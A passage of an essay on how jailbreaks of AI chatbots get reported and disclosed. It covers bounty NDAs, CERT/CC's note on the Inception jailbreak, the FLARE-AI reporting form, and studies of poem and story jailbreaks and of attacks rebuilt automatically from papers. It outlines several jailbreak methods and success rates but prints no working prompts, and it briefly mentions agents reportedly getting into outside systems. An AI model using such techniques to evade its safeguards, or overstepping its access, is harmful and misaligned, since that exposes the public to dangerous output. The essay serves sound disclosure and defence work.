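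Participants thus lose the choices that attack researchers usually have. They cannot count on being allowed to publish after 90 days or to describe the type of attack while withholding the prompt, and Anthropic's terms would require consent even for a demonstration on a retired model. Researchers who don't join keep those choices but give up the payment and the access.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA can stop a jailbreak from leaking before the vendor has blocked it, but they want NDAs to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could warn governments and other affected vendors at any time. The narrower NDA would keep most of the protection, because the prompts and outputs are what an attacker would want.

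Anthropic is stricter about disclosure deadlines with other companies than with itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that, from January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days to fix serious flaws its models find in their software before it publishes the flaws. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than software bugs, which would justify a longer period for Anthropic's own models, but not an indefinite one.

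In each programme, the company decides how serious a finding is, and in paid programmes this also affects how much it owes the finder. Anthropic reserves the decision to its "sole criteria and discretion". Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, so they have a reason to understate how serious findings are. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and reports that these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the conflict of interest is clear without it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published grading rubrics and appeals to an independent expert.

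For its cyber programme, Anthropic published a draft scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how much it adds to an attacker's capabilities, the range of attacks it assists, the effort needed to use it, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Anthropic may raise the score but not lower it. Outsiders can use the scale to dispute a score, although Anthropic still assigns it.

Anthropic's scale also accounts for disclosure. A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score for availability, while one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted finder has kept secret can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity rating even though the technique has not changed.

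Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones, and the timing supports this. The difference between the two fields may also matter, because software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has exposed, but no similar fix can protect people from a published method for making a pathogen.

### Reporting a jailbreak without joining a bounty

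Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher who is not accepted into a bounty, or will not sign the NDA, has nowhere to report a weapons-related jailbreak safely. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic. Its public security policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public forums, if the jailbreaks get a model to give information about biological threats.

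However, a company that provides an address for reports may not reply to them. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also excludes model problems from its bounty and directs them to a safety address. Barton-Cooper sent the chemical weapons report there but says no person ever replied. xAI may have read the report and even blocked the jailbreak without saying so, but a researcher who gets no reply cannot tell, and so has no good way to decide when it would be safe to publish.

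Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to approach people they knew inside a company to get a finding to the right team. Most researchers have no such contacts, and those who do may be reluctant to annoy those contacts by publishing.

### Safe harbour

Testing a model for harmful output usually breaks the vendor's usage rules, so researchers may want a promise of protection before they start. Piao and colleagues found such a promise, called a safe harbour clause, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. But the clause may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

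In its security policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research done in good faith and within the policy, but it alone decides which research qualifies. Someone who jailbreaks Claude and reports it to the address provided has done what Anthropic asks, but cannot be sure that the promise covers work outside the bounty's scope. Anthropic also supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation and sets no deadline for giving it.

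In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a broader promise than Anthropic's clause, which covers only legal action. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, they asked large AI developers to protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions as well as from legal action. A lawsuit would be more frightening, but a suspension is much easier for a company to impose and can end a project overnight.

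A vendor can offer a safe harbour without letting criminals test its defences. It can require researchers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have proved the flaw, and report it promptly, as Anthropic does for ordinary security research. It is harder to tell a genuine researcher from an attacker who claims to be one when both send the same prompts. Registering testers in advance would help, but it would exclude people who discover a jailbreak by accident.

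### What the British agencies advised

In September 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) gave cautious support to public reporting programmes. Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, covered both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes for what they call safeguard bypasses, which include jailbreaks. Professional Security reported that their advice drew partly on the institute's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

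They hoped such programmes would keep safeguards effective after a model's release and encourage researchers to disclose responsibly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warned that sorting through reports could take a lot of work, and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer. Before inviting outsiders, a developer should have sound basic security, look for weaknesses internally and deal with what it finds. It should then define the programme's scope clearly and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

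The agencies left open how public the programmes should be, what rewards to offer, and how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used. They therefore took no side in the later dispute over NDAs. Their warning about workload is relevant to Piao and colleagues' recommendation that vendors with no reporting channel publish at least an email address. xAI had already published one when Barton-Cooper wrote to it.

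## Reporting one jailbreak to many companies: the Inception case

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on eight companies' chatbots has to write eight reports under eight sets of rules, and some of the companies may never answer. In early 2025, Dave Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle, who had each found a jailbreak that worked on many companies' chatbots, reported them to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC contacted the vendors and published a joint warning on April 25, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025).

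Few people knew of this route. That February, Fortune's *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (2025) said there was no way to report flaws in a model's behaviour and no public database of flaws in language models. The first claim was too strong, because Google and Microsoft had accepted reports of some attacks on models since 2023. But neither company would have passed a report on to its competitors. CERT/CC sent its first messages to the vendors 16 days after the article appeared.

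### What CERT/CC published

Kuszmar's jailbreak, which he called Inception, hides a forbidden request inside layers of fiction. Liddle's jailbreak starts by asking the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC has refused since 2000 to publish exploit code, so it described each jailbreak in a few sentences and printed no prompts.

Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's service. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Both used almost the same wording on each service they affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. The companies train their models separately, so the cause probably lies in something their training methods share, and a fix at one company would not protect the others.

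CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. It was more worried that they worked on so many systems, and that a determined attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails or malware. It also pointed out that attackers can hide their activity by working through a well-known, legitimate chatbot.

The outline probably helped attackers little, because jailbreaks based on fiction were already common and a reader would still have had to find wording that worked. Defenders may have lost more, because CERT/CC named products but not model versions, and gave no success rates or numbers of attempts. A company that had built a customer service tool on one of these models could not tell from the note whether its version was vulnerable or how often the jailbreak worked. The note also comes in a machine-readable format that lets security teams match warnings against the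 software they run, but this is hard to do without version numbers.

### Which vendors responded

The note includes a dated entry for each vendor that CERT/CC contacted. Researchers who report privately to one company rarely leave such a record.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Published statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes, dated March 27 |
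| Google | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X, for Grok | April 8 | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although CERT/CC lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. Microsoft may have learned of them another way, or CERT/CC may have treated Copilot as a product built on OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek never denied that the jailbreak worked, but it disputed what kind of flaw it was. Kuszmar's example apparently included what looked like the model's hidden instructions and internal settings, and DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It therefore classed the report as a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. Its entry gives its Inception status as "Not Affected", while the main text of the same note lists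 DeepSeek among the services on which Inception works. The status labels come from software security, where a product either contains the faulty code or doesn't. A vendor that regards jailbreaks as ordinary model behaviour can truthfully call itself unaffected.

CERT/CC also wrote that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the vendor entries contain only DeepSeek's statement and list the other six vendors' status as "Unknown". Some of those six may have told CERT/CC about a fix in confidence, but readers cannot tell which vendors changed anything. In the note, CERT/CC doesn't mention any test of the changes.

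### What a coordinator adds

When Nasr and colleagues reported the ChatGPT attack, they chose the recipient, discussed the details with OpenAI and decided what to publish. Kuszmar and Liddle gave up some of that control by reporting through CERT/CC, but they didn't have to find a contact at each company or persuade seven companies to accept the same publication date. CERT/CC also doesn't pay for reports, so it has no bounty contract that could stop a finder from warning a second vendor.

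When vendors learn of a flaw at different times, a common publication date gives some of them less time to respond. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after its first report to a vendor, and here it waited 50. But X learned of the problem more than a month after OpenAI did and had 17 days. CERT/CC did not explain why X heard later. It may have had trouble reaching the right person, or Kuszmar and Liddle may have tested Grok later than the other models. Postponing publication to give X more time would have delayed the warning to users of seven other services, and OpenAI needed less than 17 days to extend its filter in the ChatGPT case.

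CERT/CC can't make a vendor reply. Its main power is to publish its note anyway, with the vendor's entry left blank. This works quite well in software security, where customers read these notes and ask their suppliers when a patch is coming. Most people who use a chatbot have never heard of CERT/CC, so a blank entry probably puts very little pressure on an AI company.

### The claim that Inception still worked in November 2026

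Kuszmar later described his findings in an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), a July 14 summary of that article, reports that his exploits worked on nearly all the major language models. He wanted companies to slow deployment and be more open, and called for large-scale safety research before they built these models into more of society.

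The article opens with a game of Fortnite in which a talking Darth Vader told Kuszmar and a colleague how to count cards in blackjack and how to make napalm. A report about that character would concern the game's publisher as well as the model's supplier. CERT/CC's list of vendors included no game publishers.

On December 5, 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Kuszmar had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Claude. According to the article, Anthropic received reports of both and marked them "resolved", but when Kuszmar tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's initial public offering, exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. Kuszmar also said that Anthropic had not answered his reports, and that even the most basic blocklist should have stopped the attack. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused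 of Recklessness as it Goes Public* dates the offering to November 19, so the test was in mid-November, about 20 months after CERT/CC first wrote to Anthropic.

The claim rests on Kuszmar's word. iGuRu.gr links to the IEEE Spectrum article, but that came out four months before the test and so cannot document it. Anthropic's entry in CERT/CC's note has no statement, so the note does not confirm that Anthropic ever called the jailbreak resolved. The seriousness of the failure also depends on which Claude model Kuszmar used, how often the prompts worked and how dangerous the answers were. Anthropic sells several models with safeguards of different strength, and giving a recipe found in any library would be a much smaller failure than giving usable advice on enriching uranium.

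If Kuszmar is right, this is a basic failure. A vendor can be excused for not removing a weakness that comes from how it trains its models, but it can block wording it has had on file for over a year. OpenAI at least blocked the prompt that Nasr and colleagues sent it.

This could have happened fairly innocently if Anthropic fixed the problem in the models it was running in 2025, closed the report, and then trained new models that had the old weakness. Software companies guard against this with regression tests, which check each new version for every old bug. An AI company could easily do the same with reported jailbreaks, and "resolved" would then tell the person who sent the report that new models would be checked too. A coordinator could also rerun the jailbreaks, and would have more reason than the vendor to publish a failure.

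iGuRu.gr adds that Kuszmar connects the unanswered report with cases in which Claude agents got into outside systems. That connection looks weak, since an agent can overstep its instructions without anybody having jailbroken it.

### Sharing between laboratories

AI companies can also warn each other directly. In 2023, after testing its models for dangerous biological knowledge, Anthropic suggested a disclosure process for AI labs to tell each other about such risks and ways to reduce them.

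Anthropic followed its own advice the next year, after its researchers found an attack they called many-shot jailbreaking. The attack exploits a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. ITPro's *A new LLM jailbreaking technique could let users exploit AI models* reported that Anthropic's own model, Claude, was at risk, as were Llama and GPT. Anthropic briefed other developers confidentially before it published its paper, and said it hoped companies would make a habit of sharing such exploits.

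In this case the company that found the flaw, Anthropic, was itself a vendor. It could test defences on its own model before it told anyone else, and it was writing to people who understood the problem and had the means to act on it. An outside researcher has none of these advantages. But a company that finds a flaw in everyone's models has a commercial reason to protect its own product first and tell its rivals later. Anthropic seems not to have done this in 2024, but only the companies involved know how much notice the others got.

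Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that all its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed a standing agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. CERT/CC began to contact vendors about Inception the same month. Five of the eight companies whose services Inception affected belonged to the Forum, and the exceptions were DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which makes Grok.

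So a member that heard about Inception could have warned four others under the agreement, and the remaining three companies would have depended on CERT/CC or Kuszmar. A closed group is probably less likely to leak, and its members may speak more frankly because nothing they say becomes public. But outsiders cannot check how much the members share, and a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member cannot tell whether the report reached the others.

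### One form for many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper that found AI flaw reporting far behind software security, proposed opening such exchanges to outsiders. It called for a standard format for flaw reports, so that a company could reproduce and rank the flaws quickly, and for vendors to run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour. It also proposed a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, including companies that build products on other companies' models.

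Several of the same researchers then built the form. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Four belonged to vendors (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI), and each accepted reports only about its own vendor's systems. The other eight, including those of the AI Incident Database, CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, took reports about any system.

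The 12 had little in common. OpenAI's security bounty form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Three let people report anonymously, nine had some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their categories of harm also differed, so a researcher who wanted to warn all the vendors in the Inception case would have had to write a separate report for each.

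Many AI researchers did not know that these systems existed. Longpre and colleagues found that many were unfamiliar even with OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and that AI researchers knew less about CERT/CC and other coordinators than software security specialists did. More than once, researchers with a flaw that affected several developers had asked the team where to send it. The usual answer was to send it to several places. This helps explain why people post jailbreaks on social media, where a single message can reach every vendor and the public at once.

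Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The security researchers among them tried the form by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Finders wanted a short form, while the people who receive reports wanted a detailed one. Developers explained that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and where the user was, because laws differ. Of these details, most existing forms include only the model's name. CERT/CC's note on Inception is less useful because it has the same gap.

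FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by asking only relevant questions. The form has eight steps, starting with a few questions that classify the problem, for example as a flaw that might cause harm or an incident that already has. The answers determine which questions appear later. The full form has between 17 and 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. In the last steps, the system turns the answers into a standard report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can have it sent to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once, or just download it, in which case FLARE-AI doesn't store or send anything.

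CERT/CC is one of the partners that receive reports this way. Two of the paper's contributors work in the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon, so the form is more likely to collect what CERT/CC needs. A finder in Kuszmar's position could now use one form to report to the vendors they choose and to CERT/CC, which could follow up with any vendors that did not answer.

The developers among the 49 experts came from Hugging Face, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia. DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, half of the eight vendors in the Inception case, are not on that list. A shared form can save a researcher many hours with the companies that helped to design it, but the others may treat a report on that form like any other unexpected email.

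FLARE-AI also leaves the reporter or a coordinator to decide how long to wait and what to publish. In the team's own comparison, it gets credit for sharing and coordination but not for public disclosure.

### A clearing house, and the risk of leaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house for jailbreaks that would receive each report once and pass it to the developers concerned. CERT/CC already does much of this, but it deals with every kind of software. A specialised body could employ people who know how to handle a report about pathogens. If the companies gave permission, it could also test each jailbreak on all the leading models before deciding whom to tell, so finders would not have to attack eight companies' systems to learn which are vulnerable.

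A clearing house could not make a company such as xAI reply. A company that ignores a researcher may take an official body more seriously, but six vendors have no statement in the Inception note, so there is limited reason to expect this. Bounty contracts are another obstacle, since the NDA in Anthropic's biology programme presumably also covers reports to a clearing house.

Wider circulation also makes a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient of a report has a 2% chance of leaking it before the vendors are ready. With eight recipients, the risk of a leak is about 15%. A form that also sends the report to databases and government agencies raises the risk further. Such leaks do happen, as with the flaw Kaminsky found in the internet's address system.

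The case for telling every affected vendor at once is stronger when attackers are likely to find the jailbreak by themselves. Inception used plain language and a familiar trick, and it worked almost unchanged on eight services. Other people could well have found something similar, so telling only one vendor would have done little to keep it secret and would have left most users exposed. If a jailbreak took a specialist team months to develop and gives reliable answers about biological weapons, the finder might reasonably tell the most capable vendors first, wait for their defences, and only then tell the others.

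A clearing house could reduce the risk by sending each recipient only the details it needs. The affected vendors need the full prompts to reproduce the problem, but the attack class, the date and the list of products are enough for an incident database.

The law can punish people for possessing or sharing images of child sexual abuse, whatever their motive. A researcher who attaches such an image generated by a model to a report may therefore commit a crime, and a system that forwards the attachment could spread the image further. Child safety experts raised this problem with Longpre and colleagues, who found that only one of the 12 existing systems, the AI Incident Database, gave people filing reports any guidance about it. FLARE-AI also provides such guidance.

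### Findings that have no patch

All these schemes assume that reported flaws will be fixed. MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops tests for AI systems, argued in June 2026 that this approach, borrowed from software patching, does not fit what AI evaluations find.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first as written and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. Across the 11 techniques they counted, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the smaller models, though there were only three of them. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the reworked prompts than to the originals.

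Nobody can patch a figure like 18.65%, because it is an average over many prompts, types of harm and techniques. The attacks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so little about them was new enough to keep secret. Because the models were open-weight, an embargo on such a result also has no natural end.

A benchmark score can also improve for the wrong reason. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer may train a model to refuse prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when the underlying request is harmless. Most reporting systems would count that as a fix, and a coordinator who reran the original prompt might accept it, but the model would be less useful and might not stop an attack that looks different.

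MLCommons still consulted companies and other interested parties before publishing. It released its overall methods and results but withheld the prompts, templates, code and detailed attack settings, and it keeps the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Withholding details without a deadline suits a finding about a model's general weakness, and it stops developers from training their models on the test.

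The objection is weaker for Inception. CERT/CC described a general weakness that several vendors shared and no quick patch could remove, but Kuszmar had also supplied specific prompts, which a vendor could block and then keep testing. When a report contains both kinds of finding, a coordinator could track them separately, setting a deadline for blocking the prompts and retesting regularly with new wording for as long as the weakness lasts. The note on Inception includes neither a deadline nor retests. CERT/CC last revised it on April 29, 2025, four days after publishing it.

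## Describing an attack without its prompts: the poetry study of 2025

In November 2025, researchers in Rome reported that many AI models will answer a harmful request if the user writes it as a poem. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine companies and found that 62% of the answers to their hand-written poems were unsafe. They withheld those poems and printed a harmless one about a baker instead. CERT/CC had shown similar restraint with Inception, but the poetry jailbreak is simpler, and anyone who has heard the idea already knows most of the attack.

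### What the team tested

The team at Icaro Lab, a collaboration between Sapienza University of Rome and the AI ethics company DexAI, wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each containing a request about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulating people or AI systems escaping human control. Every model received each poem once, with no follow-up. Three open-weight models labelled the answers safe or unsafe by majority vote, and five people checked a sample of 600 answers from the study.

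Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none. Because 20 poems is a small set, the team also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful prose prompts from MLCommons into verse. Across the 25 models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the prose to 43.07% for the verse. The increase was much larger for DeepSeek's models, from 9.90% to 72.04%, than for Anthropic's, from 2.11% to 5.24%.

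The paper overstates some of its results. Success rates were about five times higher in verse on average, and the 18-fold increase mentioned in the abstract comes from a single model, Qwen3 Max. "Universal" is also an exaggeration, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to the converted poems than to the prose originals. The judges counted any compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, so the 62% figure doesn't measure how many answers would have helped somebody build a weapon.

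The researchers suspect that models learn to refuse mainly from requests in plain prose, and that their refusals depend too much on familiar wording. They don't yet know which feature of a poem makes the attack work. Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, told DW that it might be the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor (*AI language models duped by poems*, 2025). He also said that nobody on the team was a specialist writer and that they may have been "terrible poets", so literary quality is probably not the reason.

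### What the team withheld and whom it told

The poem about the baker has the same structure as the real ones but asks only how to make a cake. The paper also reveals much of the method by describing that structure, naming the model that converted the 1,200 prompts and summarising the instructions it received.

The researchers told WIRED that the poems were too dangerous to share, adding that "it's probably easier than one might think, which is precisely why we're being cautious" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). This is an odd reason to withhold them, because hiding 20 poems protects little if writing one is easy. Publishing them would still save an attacker some time, because the team had already tested them.

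Private disclosure could have done more. Farrant (2025) reports in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that the team contacted all the companies before publication and offered them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had responded by then, confirming that it was reviewing the study. The paper has no section on disclosure, and neither Farrant nor WIRED gives the date of the messages, so outsiders cannot tell how much notice the companies had.

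How much notice vendors get before publication matters more here than whether the poems are withheld. During an embargo, a vendor can train its models on verse or add a filter before the public learns of the idea. Once the idea is public, withholding the poems protects only the remaining details. But several of the 25 models were open-weight, so notice could not have protected the copies already downloaded.

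### How the press retold it

The idea spread quickly, but some reports got details wrong. WIRED opened its article by telling readers they could get ChatGPT to help build a nuclear bomb, although GPT-5 had given unsafe answers to only two of the 20 poems. It also said that the method worked on all 25 models, but GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers to the hand-written poems. Farrant wrote that the 20 poems asked for hate speech, sexual content and instructions for self-harm, but those topics come from the MLCommons prompts. Digital Watch's *Poetic prompts reveal gaps in AI safety, according to study* gave the failure rate of two Meta models as 20%, while the paper gives 70%.

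In May 2026 The Indian Express said that the researchers had used poetry to trick 31 AI systems. That number probably comes from a later study by the same lab, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models on five literary and scholarly styles other than poetry.

The secrecy about the poems did not cause these errors, since anyone with the paper could correct them from its tables. But the secrecy may have made the story more exciting. Futurism's headline for Landymore's article, *AI Researchers Say They’ve Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, presented the decision to withhold the poems as the news.

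The article in The Indian Express also quoted a line of verse as the opening of a prompt that had got models to explain how to do the most damage with a hidden bomb. It gave no source for the line. One line is not a working prompt, but it is a more realistic example than the researchers put in their paper.

### How much detail to print

In January 2026 the lab published a second attack, which hides the harmful request in a short story. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) again withheld the working prompts but printed a template with the dangerous passage removed. The template gives more detail than the poem about the baker but less than a full prompt would. The table sets out the choices.

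| What the researcher publishes | What an attacker still has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the attack class | Find a method, then write and test prompts | A headline saying that poems fool chatbots |
| A harmless example | Adapt it to a harmful request and test the result | The poem about the baker |
| The method | Write and test prompts | CERT/CC's outline of Inception |
| Redacted prompts | Fill in what the researcher removed | The template for stories from Bisconti and colleagues |
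| Full prompts | Copy them and hope that they still work | The 2023 paper on ChatGPT's training data |
| Code | Run it, perhaps on other models too | Dropbox's script for finding repetitive inputs |

How much each level reveals depends on the attack. Even experienced engineers would need substantial work to rebuild the UK AI Security Institute's boundary point jailbreaking from the public paper, so its name alone is almost useless to an attacker. For the poetry attack, the first row of the table contains most of what an attacker needs.

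Researchers can also publish some parts of their work and withhold others. *ADVERSA* withholds the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of its five test objectives, though researchers can ask the author for the full material. The author told no vendor about the attacks because the literature already covered the general tricks. But the paper's list of released tools includes the language model that wrote the attack prompts. Anyone with the hardware to run that model could use it to write new ones, so withholding the old prompts achieves rather little.

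*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) divides its material into two sets. The public set has the test procedure, the scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts. In the printed outputs, neutral placeholders replace details such as file paths and system commands, but the order of the steps stays visible. The restricted set contains the complete transcripts. Schwarz shares it in confidence with peer reviewers, who can verify the results, and with the affected vendors, who can reproduce the flaws and check their fixes. Schwarz says every affected vendor was contacted.

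This seems better than leaving each request to the author's judgement, because it settles in advance who may see the data and for what purpose. It still leaves out most other researchers. Icaro Lab, by contrast, decides case by case, at its sole discretion, who can see more of its material on the story attack. A critic of the work might reasonably wonder whether the lab would grant their request.

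### What readers cannot check

Within weeks, João Queiroz, a researcher at the Federal University of Juiz de Fora in Brazil, objected that withholding the poems created a conflict between security and verifiability. In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), he accepts that the effect looks robust but wants independent replication. Language models wrote most of the poems and did most of the judging, and nobody else can audit either step without the texts. Linguists also can't examine whether verse itself defeats the safeguards or whether any sufficiently unusual wording would.

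The paper gives readers some specific reasons to want the poems:

- One table caption calls the hand-written poems the "Top 20" prompts. If the team wrote more and kept the best, 62% overstates how well a typical poem works.
- The text counts eight poems about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and three about loss of control. The table of results lists seven and four.
- The tables compare the 1,200 converted prompts with their prose originals but give no prose results for the 20 hand-written poems. Readers cannot tell how much of the 62% is due to the verse.

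The story study has a similar problem. It reports a 71.3% success rate for its 40 stories, but three of its tables give the same figure for the ten best prompts. These may all be drafting errors, and someone with the data could probably resolve them quickly.

### Fixing the data in place with a commitment

Researchers can make withheld data easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which lets a reviewer confirm later that nobody has altered the data. The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string.

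The researcher puts all the prompts and answers into an archive, m, adds a long random number, r, and calculates

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. The researcher publishes c and keeps r and m private. A year later, say, a reviewer receives r and m in confidence and repeats the calculation. If the result equals c, the archive is the one that existed when the researcher published c. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider who suspected the exact wording of a short prompt could hash that wording and see whether it matched.

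Schwarz offers reviewers and affected vendors such a commitment for the restricted archive, so that auditors can confirm that they all received the same unmodified data. Printing the string in the paper would be easy and would let everyone see when the researcher finalized the data.

A commitment cannot show that the data are genuine, since a researcher can commit to invented answers. It also cannot show how the researcher chose the prompts, unless it was made before the experiment. If, before testing, Icaro Lab had published a commitment to every poem it had written, a reviewer could now determine what "Top 20" means. Committing to each poem separately would also let a reviewer inspect three at random without the lab sharing the other 17.

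### Rebuilding an attack from its description

The case for leaving out prompts and code rests on the gap in skill between experts and novices that Shevlane and Dafoe described. Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab relied on this gap in January 2026, when they wrote that their description of the story attack was sufficient for "qualified professionals" to reproduce the setup, while limiting how widely the technique would spread. Language models have since narrowed that gap, because they can do some of the expert's work.

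In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads papers about jailbreaks and writes programs that carry out the attacks. One commercial language model plans the program, a second writes it and a third checks it against the plan. The system rebuilt 30 attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. For 22 of them it could consult the original researchers' code, but for the other eight it had only the text of the paper.

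Fang and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack under the original paper's conditions. On average, the success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. That average makes the system look slightly more accurate than it was, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. Still, most of the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals.

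This is strong evidence that withholding code no longer keeps an attack from people who cannot program, at least when the paper describes the attack fully. It is weaker evidence about withholding prompts, because the system copies prompt templates from the papers word for word, and Fang and colleagues don't report a test on papers with the templates removed. A fair test would give the system only redacted papers and compare the results. The UK AI Security Institute's trial with engineers came closer to such a test, but it tested people on one unusually difficult attack.

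The original poetry study gives some evidence of whether an outsider could recreate the attack without the withheld poems. A language model converted 1,200 prompts into poems without human editing, and the poems succeeded 43% of the time. The model had five of the withheld poems to imitate, which an outside reader would not have. Galisai and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite prompts for their later benchmark. The five styles they tried succeeded between 36.8% and 65.0% of the time, compared with 3.84% for the original prompts. The lab's researchers wrote the instructions for the rewriting, so this is not quite the same as a stranger starting from a newspaper article.

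Withholding the poems forces an attacker to experiment. If each new poem had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 81% of the time. At the 5.24% rate for Anthropic's models, that figure would be about 15%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one poem is more likely to refuse a similar one. Failed attempts also give a vendor a chance to detect the attacker if the model runs on the vendor's servers, but not if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home.

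### Was it worth withholding the poems?

Queiroz, or anybody else, can check the main finding without Icaro Lab's texts by writing new poems and seeing whether models refuse them. Only the lab's own data can confirm the exact figures, such as the 62%. Because the attack is easy to rebuild, withholding the poems hindered science less than the critics feared, and it probably protected the public less than the lab hoped.

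The case for withholding a prompt depends on its topic. A tested poem about enriching uranium is worth withholding even if it saves an attacker only an hour, because the possible harm is so large and few readers need to see it. The case is much weaker for a poem that asks a chatbot to defame somebody. The lab could have published a few dozen converted prompts from the milder MLCommons categories, which would have given readers real examples to criticise. It could have kept the rest in a restricted archive and printed a commitment to the full set.

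By April 2026 the lab was sharing far more. Galisai and colleagues linked their paper to a public repository for the benchmark, which has 7,047 items, including some on weapons. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, an entry in a UK government catalogue of AI tests, has public instructions for downloading and running it. Vendors can therefore test every new model without asking the lab, but attackers can use the same files. The risk may have seemed acceptable because, as Piercosma Bisconti said in The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), a prompt can get past the safeguards in "nearly any stylistic way you want". If that is true, hiding one style achieves little, and vendors need examples of many styles.

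Outsiders can also use the benchmark to see whether models are improving. Anthropic's models had the lowest failure rate on the rewritten prompts, at 16.73%, while several other companies' models failed more than 65% of the time. But verse is not among the five styles, so these results do not show whether any of the nine companies fixed the attack the lab had reported to them.

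## Publishing the code: the adversarial suffix attack of 2023

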